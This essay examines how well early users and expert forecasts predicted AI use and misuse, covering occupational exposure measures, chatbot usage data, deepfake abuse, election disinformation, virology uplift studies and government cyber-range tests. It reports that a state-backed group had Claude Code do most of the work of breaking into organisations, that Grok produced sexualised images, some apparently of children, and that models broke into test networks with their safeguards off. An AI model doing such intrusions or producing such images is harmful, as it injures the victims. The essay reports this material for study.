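In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of each American job a language model could affect. It rated the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's average score is its theoretical exposure. The paper concluded that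 language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%.

Eloundou and colleagues shared the rating with GPT-4 and with people who had reviewed earlier models' output for OpenAI. The human raters therefore knew a lot about language models but had done few of the jobs. They were judging what was possible. The paper explicitly makes no prediction about how quickly anyone would adopt the technology, although people often cite its figures as if it did.

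In March 2026 Anthropic combined these ratings with records of how people use its model Claude to create a measure called observed exposure. The measure counts a task as covered if the raters thought it feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do together with Claude get half. The measure then averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of the working week.

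Suppose a job has five tasks that each take one day a week, and the raters gave four of them a 1 and the fifth a 0. Its theoretical exposure is 80%. If Claude's records show plenty of use for two of the tasks, one that users hand over to Claude and one that they share with it, the job's observed exposure is (1 + 0.5)/5, or 30%.

Computer and mathematical jobs as a whole had a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Observed exposure was zero for 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

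The 33% probably underestimates how much of this work people do with AI, since it leaves out the use of other companies' models and halves the weight of shared work. But some of the gap is real. For example, the raters thought a language model could help authorise prescription refills, and Anthropic agrees, yet it has never seen Claude do this. The reason could be the law, the pharmacy's software or the need for someone to check the result, and a rater who considers only the task wouldn't notice any of these.

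The ratings were much better at predicting which kinds of work people would use AI for. In Anthropic's data, 97% of use fell within tasks that the raters had thought feasible. This was a fairly easy test, because chatbots can't do physical work, and a simple rule of "desk work but not physical work" might have done nearly as well. More impressively, 68% of use was for tasks with a score of 1. In the first version of their paper, Eloundou and colleagues had estimated that a model alone could greatly speed up only about 15% of tasks, so these tasks' share of use was more than four times their share of all tasks.

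Anthropic also compared both measures with the US government's projections of job growth up to 2034. For every extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while theoretical exposure alone showed no such relationship. This is weak support for observed exposure because the projections are forecasts, and Anthropic notes that the government's past projections have predicted little better than extending earlier trends in a straight line.

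Anthropic expects use to grow until it fills the gap between the two measures, though an earlier attempt to rate jobs gives some reason for doubt. Around 2009, economists judged that companies could move about a quarter of US jobs abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs were still growing healthily. The economists may well have been right that the work could move. But a rating of what is feasible gives an upper limit, and use may stay far below it for decades.

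### Asking users what AI can do

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, which asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, because they knew about uses that Claude's records had missed and obstacles that the 2023 raters hadn't seen. Users with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, the more experienced group was especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

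This is some evidence that practitioners can see things about their own jobs that outside raters can't. But the respondents were very different from typical workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic had also left out people who rarely used Claude.

Nearly 6 in 10 respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year's time, and over a third expected it to manage most or nearly all of it. Those who already delegated the most work to AI had the highest expectations. The expected increase was about the same in every occupation, including jobs as different as software engineer and construction manager. Anthropic suggests that AI may be improving across the board. Respondents may instead have been reporting a general impression of how fast AI is improving, which they could have got from the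 news. If so, their knowledge of their own work helped them describe the present but added little to their forecasts.

### What people ask chatbots for

Much of the early commentary on ChatGPT was about homework, internet search and programming. Within a week of its release, *The Atlantic* published an article declaring the college essay dead, and in January 2023 New York City's schools blocked the site. Google's managers reportedly treated ChatGPT as an emergency for their search business.

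The first large study of what people did with ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, came from OpenAI and outside economists in September 2025. It used software to sort 1.5 million conversations without anyone reading them. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, about three-quarters of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only about 30% of use was for work. Programming and self-expression, which includes people talking about their feelings, were niche uses.

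OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly, and its October 2026 release covers a million requests a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of the release's spreadsheets.

| Share of ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
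| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From people with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From people aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |

A forecast made in July 2024 from how people were then using ChatGPT would have correctly predicted that writing and practical guidance would remain among its main uses two years later. It would have greatly overestimated use for work and programming, and missed most of the growth in images. Observing users more closely could not have helped much with images, because the tools that made them popular came out in 2025 and 2026.

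ChatGPT probably received more work requests even as their share fell. It had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, and OpenAI said more than a billion people were using it two years later. If each person sent as many requests as before, work requests roughly tripled, and even programming requests grew by about 70%. Their shares fell because new users sent so many other kinds of requests.

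According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the figures also leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Programmers who moved from the chat window to Codex are therefore no longer counted. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* contrasts the excitement about coding tools with how little coding the 2025 study found. That contrast is fair for the public as a whole, but these data can't show how much programmers use AI. Anthropic saw the same move among its customers, where programming fell as a share of chats and rose among requests that software sends directly to Claude.

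The trend is also hard to trace back because OpenAI recalculated the earlier months. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that the 2025 study put non-work use above 70% by June 2025. But the recalculated series puts it at 67.8% for September 2026.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides similar evidence without relying on the company. About 66,000 American adults shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, 3.4 million in all. Health was the largest of 28 subjects and the main topic of one conversation in ten. Overall, 22% of conversations touched on health or emotional support, and about a fifth of those, or roughly 4% of all conversations, were requests for emotional support. Participants volunteered to share their chats, so people with more private uses may not have taken part.

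Task ratings couldn't have predicted most of this, because O*NET lists only what people do in paid jobs. Even at work, people's use of ChatGPT differs somewhat from what a list of tasks would suggest. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that making decisions accounts for 21.6% of Americans' work requests and computer tasks for 6.7%. David Deming, an economist who co-wrote the 2025 study, told Harvard (2025) that teachers mostly used it to document and record information, not to teach, and that salespeople mostly used it for decisions and problem-solving, not to sell. A rater who scores a salesperson's tasks one at a time might rate most of them low and miss the help ChatGPT gives with decisions across all of them.

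### Newcomers and long-standing users

The shift away from using AI for work could be temporary. If newcomers start by asking for recipes and later run agents, today's heavy users show where everyone else is heading.

Anthropic's data appear to support this. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months before February 2026 with more recent users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations among people who had joined a year earlier, compared with 44% among the newest users. The tasks whose users were most experienced included AI research and start-up fundraising, while those whose users were newest included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

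The higher success rate that Axios mentioned comes from the same report. The gap was about 5 percentage points overall, 3 among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 after Anthropic also allowed for country, model and type of use. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

These data come from one week in February, so they compare different people and can't show whether anyone changed. Anthropic warns that the earliest users may have been more technical from the start. The data also leave out people who stopped using Claude, and their absence alone can change a group's overall habits. If 100 people join, 40 for work and 60 for personal reasons, and 36 of the first group and 24 of the second are still there a year later, the share of work users rises from 40% to 60% even though nobody has changed what they do.

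Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) avoided this problem in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* by following individuals. They studied about 12,000 people who started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Because frequent users are rare, they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more. They then compared what each person did in the first and last quarters of their active days.

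People's habits hardly changed. From the start, the most frequent users wrote more complex messages and did more programming and professional writing. Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes in any one person over time. People also tended to cover 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end.

Yet the behaviour of Copilot's users as a group changed in those six months. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while more complex research rose from 13% to 19%, and requests to write something nearly doubled to 12%. Most of the change came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones.

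Copilot's newcomers moved towards what its frequent users already did, so frequent use was a good indicator there, even though individuals weren't learning. ChatGPT's and Claude's newcomers moved the other way, towards personal and casual use. One likely reason is that the products started differently. Many people first met Copilot as part of a search engine and used it like one, so they had plenty of room to do more with it. Claude's first users included many programmers, so almost anyone who came later would be less technical. Whether early users' behaviour predicts later use seems to depend on how unusual those users are, which observers may not be able to tell at the time.

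OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) seems to contradict Hicke and Tomlinson. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the count of tasks tried is cumulative, so it can't fall. Someone who asked for help with a tax form once, in month two, is still counted as having tried that task in month six. The rise in messages is better evidence of growing use, though people may be sending more messages about the same things.

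The Copilot study covers only six months of one product, and it ended in September 2024, before coding agents worked well. Programmers did change how they worked in the winter of 2025–26, when agents suddenly improved. People may therefore keep their habits until they have a strong reason to change them, such as a large improvement in the technology.

Later ChatGPT users seem to be following earlier ones in making fewer ordinary web searches. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used households' web browsing records to track ordinary searches after people took up ChatGPT. Searches rose at first and then declined, and they declined sooner among households that adopted after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's own search feature to everyone. Earlier adopters reached a similar decline after 20 to 30 weeks. Google's managers were right to worry, at least about the direction.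 The later group's searches probably declined sooner because ChatGPT had improved, so a forecast based on the first group's timing would have put the decline too late.

Heavy users talk most about delegating tasks to AI, but there is less evidence that this habit is spreading. A second study titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed about 200,000 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people handed ChatGPT a task did not grow, while the share in which they disclosed something personal grew to a fifth or more. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) described people as moving from questions to tasks, but its main evidence is that people delegate more at work than outside it. That comparison doesn't show a change over time, and work has become a smaller share of ChatGPT use.

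### Three inventions by users

Averages can hide a few people who are far ahead. Three stories about AI are often cited as examples of users discovering something before the laboratories did, much as the lead-user studies would suggest.

The oldest is about AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid version ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, players and other early users noticed in July 2020 that GPT-3 usually got multiplication wrong but could do it if a character in the story worked through the problem aloud. GPT-3 writes one piece of text at a time, based on everything written so far. Asked for 24 × 17, it had to produce the answer at once, but if it first wrote, as a character, that 24 × 10 is 240 and 24 × 7 is 168, it only had to add the two numbers.

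Gwern publicised the trick at the time, so this isn't a neutral account, but there is other support for it. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, an article by the game's maker that Gwern dates to 2021, describes putting a "reason" line between a question and its answer. In January 2022, researchers at Google published the paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting that made the idea famous. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak notes that this was 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and takes the delay as a sign that companies can't reliably find out what a model can do before they release it.

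So the players were the first to get GPT-3 to write out its reasoning, but researchers at DeepMind had already trained a model to do this on maths problems in 2017. The Google paper measured the effect, which the players hadn't done. On one set of school maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's largest model from 18% to 57%, but it helped only large models. AI companies later trained models to reason this way by default, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

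A more recent case is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger, an independent Austrian programmer, released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, manage a calendar and run programs without supervision. It became very popular in January 2026, and in February Steinberger joined OpenAI to work on personal agents.

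Steinberger combined these pieces and released the result before the big companies did. But the general idea wasn't new, because OpenAI had been selling an agent that could operate a web browser since January 2025, and OpenClaw depended on the big companies' models. Large companies also had more to lose from an agent with access to someone's whole computer, so they may have held back out of caution rather than lack of foresight. Steinberger wasn't an ordinary heavy user either, as he had founded a successful software company.

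The account of the third case comes from Anthropic itself. The company released Claude Code for programmers in February 2025. When it launched Cowork, a version for other kinds of office work, in January 2026, it explained that people had quickly begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides programming. In the announcement, Anthropic mostly credited developers who had used a tool they already knew for other jobs, such as planning holidays and making slides. Many people remember non-programmers leading the way, and some did, including lawyers and marketing staff at Anthropic. This is also a flattering story for a company to tell about a new product. Still, Anthropic acted on it, and Cowork grew quickly enough that by June the company had to change how it measured Claude's use.

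These are good examples of the indicator claim, but none supports the accuracy claim. The players were trying to make a game work, and there's no record of them forecasting that AI companies would build models around their trick. The examples are also famous because they succeeded. Users have invented thousands of other ways to use language models, and most have disappeared. For a while in 2023, people advised promising a chatbot a tip or threatening it to get better answers. Researchers at the Wharton School tested both in 2025 and found that neither made a reliable difference overall.

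AutoGPT is a closer comparison with OpenClaw. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released it in March 2023. It gave GPT-4 a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps by itself. Within weeks it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. But it tended to get stuck in loops and run up bills, and most people soon stopped using it. Its fans were right that people would want agents, but about two years too early. A business planned for that autumn on the basis of the excitement in April 2023 would probably have failed, and OpenClaw's early numbers were much like AutoGPT's.

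Researchers can also mistake a few enthusiasts for the public. WildChat, a public collection of millions of chatbot conversations, has been a standard source for studies of how people use AI. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's most frequent users. Among occasional users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's. The companies' figures differ even more. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of chats with Claude in February 2026, while programming, maths and data analysis made up 4.6% of requests to ChatGPT in September. Differences in how the two companies sort conversations can't explain most of this sevenfold gap.

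Claude Code's users still work differently from everyone else, even on the same tasks. The typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one instruction, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chats and Cowork, according to Anthropic's June report. People also delegated more in Claude Code when using the same model, so better models alone are unlikely to close the gap.

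## How AI is misused: early offenders and expert warnings

People who use AI to cheat, harass or attack others can be early adopters too, and their behavior may show what later offenders will do. Nobody seems to have asked them for forecasts, so evidence about them is relevant only to the indicator claim. Experts were publishing warnings about misuse years before ChatGPT, and enough time has passed to compare those warnings with what the first offenders were already doing.

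### Two sets of warnings

In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, computer security and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out the conclusions in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more victims, and to make new attacks possible.

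They reasoned, for example, that a fraudster who researches each victim and writes a personal message succeeds more often than one who sends the same email to millions, but that the research takes skilled labour. Software that did this work would let the fraudster send personal messages to many more victims. The argument has held up well, perhaps because it doesn't depend on which program does the work. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a later workshop, describes romance scammers who use language models to keep up emotional conversations with many victims in several languages.

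Brundage and colleagues also wrote scenarios, which they said were not definitive forecasts. In one, fraudsters might eventually appear as somebody else on a video call. In early 2024, about a year after the five-year period ended, a company employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with fake senior colleagues. In another scenario, an office cleaning robot carried a bomb to a government minister, and nobody has reported anything like it. The scenarios had no probabilities, so there is no fair way to give them a Brier score.

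Two years after the Oxford meeting, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government met at University College London to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. They rated 18 categories of crime on harm, profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers then combined the ratings:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

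A crime therefore scored high only if it was likely to succeed and would do a lot of damage. Impersonation with fake audio or video ranked highest. The top group also included personalised phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords), AI-written fake news and terrorist attacks with driverless vehicles. Impersonation and phishing with AI are now common. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and no terrorist attack with one has made the news, though the 15 years run until 2034.

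None of the 18 categories covered fake sexual images of real people. The participants ranked AI-assisted stalking near the bottom because they thought it harmed one person at a time and couldn't really be done on a large scale. The same reasoning would have put sexual images low on the list, but it overlooks the possibility that many offenders will each target one victim.

### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Other users began making their own, and the name came to mean any realistic fake made with AI. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018.

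Brundage and colleagues were finishing their report at the time and added a paragraph about the videos. They saw the videos as an early sign that people would stop believing video, which was a reasonable worry. But the people on the forum wanted sexual images of women who hadn't agreed to appear in any, and so did most people who made deepfake videos in the following years.

According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2019), the cybersecurity company Deeptrace found 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 in July 2019. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that 96% were pornographic and that all of those showed women. The magazine Vice pointed out that political actors might use deepfakes one day, but that people were already using them to target and harass women.

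Deeptrace used only sources on the English-speaking internet. Its 96% figure may also be too high, because pornographic sites publish openly, while fake political clips in private chat groups are almost impossible to count. But the pattern lasted into 2023, when the American company Home Security Heroes counted about 95,800 deepfake videos and classed 98% as pornographic.

The first forum was a much better guide to the kind of abuse than to its scale. If the number of videos had kept growing as fast as it did between Deeptrace's two counts, there would have been nearly a million by mid-2023, about ten times as many as Home Security Heroes found. After that, counting videos no longer captured the scale of the abuse, because apps had appeared that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to do this to photographs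 of women, often in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The victims also changed. Nearly all the women in the pornographic videos Deeptrace studied were actresses or musicians, but later offenders targeted classmates, colleagues and former partners. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated that offenders had made sexual deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries in the previous year. Someone who had studied the 2017 forum would have correctly predicted that the abuse would be sexual and aimed at women. But although schools needed the warning more, that person would probably have advised film stars to prepare.

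Legislators responded slowly. In 2019 Virginia extended its ban on sharing sexual images without consent to cover deepfakes, and California gave victims the right to sue. Congress did not pass a national law, the Take It Down Act, until 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. In Britain, creating a sexual deepfake of someone without consent became a crime in February 2026. A government that had taken the first forum as a warning would have had about seven years to prepare.

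### Political disinformation

California passed a second deepfake law in the same week of 2019, against deceptive videos of candidates in the 60 days before an election. Experts stressed this danger most. Tech Brew reported at the time that they feared a "superweapon" for propagandists.

By 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections, anyone could cheaply fake a politician's voice. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary that January, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, identified 16 AI fakes that went viral during that year's British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content made up less than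 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections.

These findings are weaker than they sound. An election happens once, so nobody can compare the result with the same election held without the fakes. Meta has a commercial interest in a low figure, and its fact-checkers see only part of what circulates. The experts also warned of harms that a count of viral fakes doesn't measure. Brundage and colleagues expected that once convincing fakes were easy to make, people could more easily dismiss genuine evidence against themselves. Politicians and other prominent people have since done this, but how much it has damaged public trust is unknown.

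Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people without deepfakes. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier research found for television-style campaign adverts. But the participants had signed up to discuss politics with a chatbot, and campaigns can't count on voters doing that. The experts' warnings about AI and elections may therefore prove early rather than wrong. Judging by the evidence available in 2026, experts overestimated deepfake propaganda and underestimated the use of AI for sexual abuse.

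One likely reason is that propagandists already had quick methods that worked. A real photograph with a false caption takes a minute to make and fools many people, and Brundage and colleagues noted that propaganda doesn't need AI to be effective. Before the apps appeared, though, making a convincing sexual image of a particular classmate took skill that few people had. As with the spreadsheet, the technology spread once people with no interest in computers had a use for it. The experts concentrated on what AI would make possible and on which victims mattered most to society, and paid less attention to what large numbers of ordinary offenders would want.

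### Reported cases

The first forum is also an easy example to pick in hindsight. To judge whether early misuse generally forecasts later misuse, researchers need a record of all kinds of misuse, including the kinds that never spread. Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google made one of the first attempts at such a record in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024). They collected 191 cases that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and classified each by what the offender did and why.

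The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money (21%) and fraud (18%). Harassment made up about 6%. Almost nine in ten cases involved people using AI's ordinary abilities, and few of those needed technical skill. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems outside research demonstrations and warned that others had probably gone unreported.

These figures seem to support the experts who worried about politics, but they come from media reports, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of misuse may attract more coverage. Fake sexual images of adults made up only 24 of the 258 uses of AI's abilities in the data, or 9%, a few years after Deeptrace had found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. Deeptrace counted videos, while the media data counts reported cases. An article about an undressing app with a hundred thousand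 customers and an article about a single fake recording of a politician would each count as one case.

Their collection also contains new practices that hadn't spread. In 2023, for example, people on TikTok used AI to make dead or missing children appear to tell their own stories. A reader couldn't have known from the data of that period whether this would become as common as undressing apps or disappear.

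The low level of skill among offenders in 2023 also turned out to be a poor forecast. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. A few of the attempts succeeded. Extrapolating from Marchal and colleagues' cases would have led someone to expect more fake voices and fake reviews. In 2018, when no offender was doing anything so advanced with AI, Brundage and colleagues already expected automated hacking.

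Companies' own reports are limited in a different way, because each company sees only what people do with its models. In February 2026 OpenAI described an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit documents suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI learned this only through that request. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the same month, concluded that AI's use in scams, blackmail and sexual imagery was well documented but that there was little systematic data on how common or serious it was.

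### The virology test

There is hardly any misuse involving biological weapons to study, so governments depend on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how the risk would change if AI gained certain abilities.

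The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it.

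Experts and superforecasters made the same kind of error about mathematics and programming tests, but this one had consequences for policy. The event that the experts estimated would multiply the risk by five had already happened when they predicted it for the next decade. They also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models well and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers.

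A later study found the opposite error. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete basic tasks relevant to work with viruses. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use mid-2025 language models. While the trial was running, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

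| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closest and the virologists furthest off, with 30 biosecurity experts in between. Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating the novices. They expected 30% to succeed without any AI, much as the experienced phone users in Pamela Hinds's study underestimated how long beginners would take. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI were 10 points apart, close to the superforecasters' 8, so they weren't much worse at judging what AI would add. Parry and colleagues also describe the differences between the groups as noisy because the groups were small.

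The trial's percentages amount to about four people succeeding with AI and five without it. The median forecaster had expected a quarter of the novices with AI to succeed. These numbers are enough to show that this didn't happen, but far too small to rule out a modest benefit. The models are also several generations old now. After learning the result, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

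The two studies suggest that specialists expected AI to answer virologists' questions later than it did, and assumed too readily that the answers would be enough for a beginner. Their risk estimates also seem to have been unstable. The first group's median estimate was that the risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, once AI passed the virology test. After AI passed it, but before the trial's results came out, the second group's median was still 0.3%. The groups had different members and slightly different definitions of an epidemic, and some people may have counted on safeguards. Still, a government that had planned for the fivefold increase would have found little sign of it in the later survey.

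### What early offenders can't show

Observers mostly see offenders who get caught or who don't mind being seen. Suppose that 900 amateurs and 100 professionals misuse AI in a year, and that investigators detect a fifth of the amateurs but only 2% of the professionals. They will report 180 amateurs and 2 professionals. Professionals will appear to be about 1% of offenders when they are really 10%, and collecting more reports of the same kind won't correct this. Professionals probably also do more than their share of the damage.

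Crime statistics have a further delay. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* points out that an act has to be known and fairly common before governments make it a crime, so a new kind of offence doesn't appear in police records at first. When Reddit users posted the first deepfakes in 2017, few places had a law that clearly covered them. Someone looking for the next form of abuse would have found it sooner in the forum than in police data, provided they knew which of thousands of forums to read.

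A catastrophe that has never happened has no early adopters, and years without one are weak evidence about its likelihood. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 0.997^10, or 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore only slightly favor the lower figure, even though the other is five times as high.

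Expert analysis can at least cover offences that nobody has committed yet, and capability tests can check part of that analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI and a security firm then spent five months building a much harder one called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

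OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test target in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public release, so the result gave a warning that records of offenders' behaviour could not have given, because no outsider could yet have misused the model.

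AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its own experts had thought the network would "hold for a lot longer". According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. Three months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and newer models then beat that projection too.

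This kind of test measures what a model can do, but it doesn't show how offenders will use it. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also notes that its simulated networks lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have. But the results probably carry over to real crime more directly than those of the virology test, because Active Site's novices had to do the laboratory work themselves, however good the advice, whereas in Zero Energy the model carried out the whole attack by itself.
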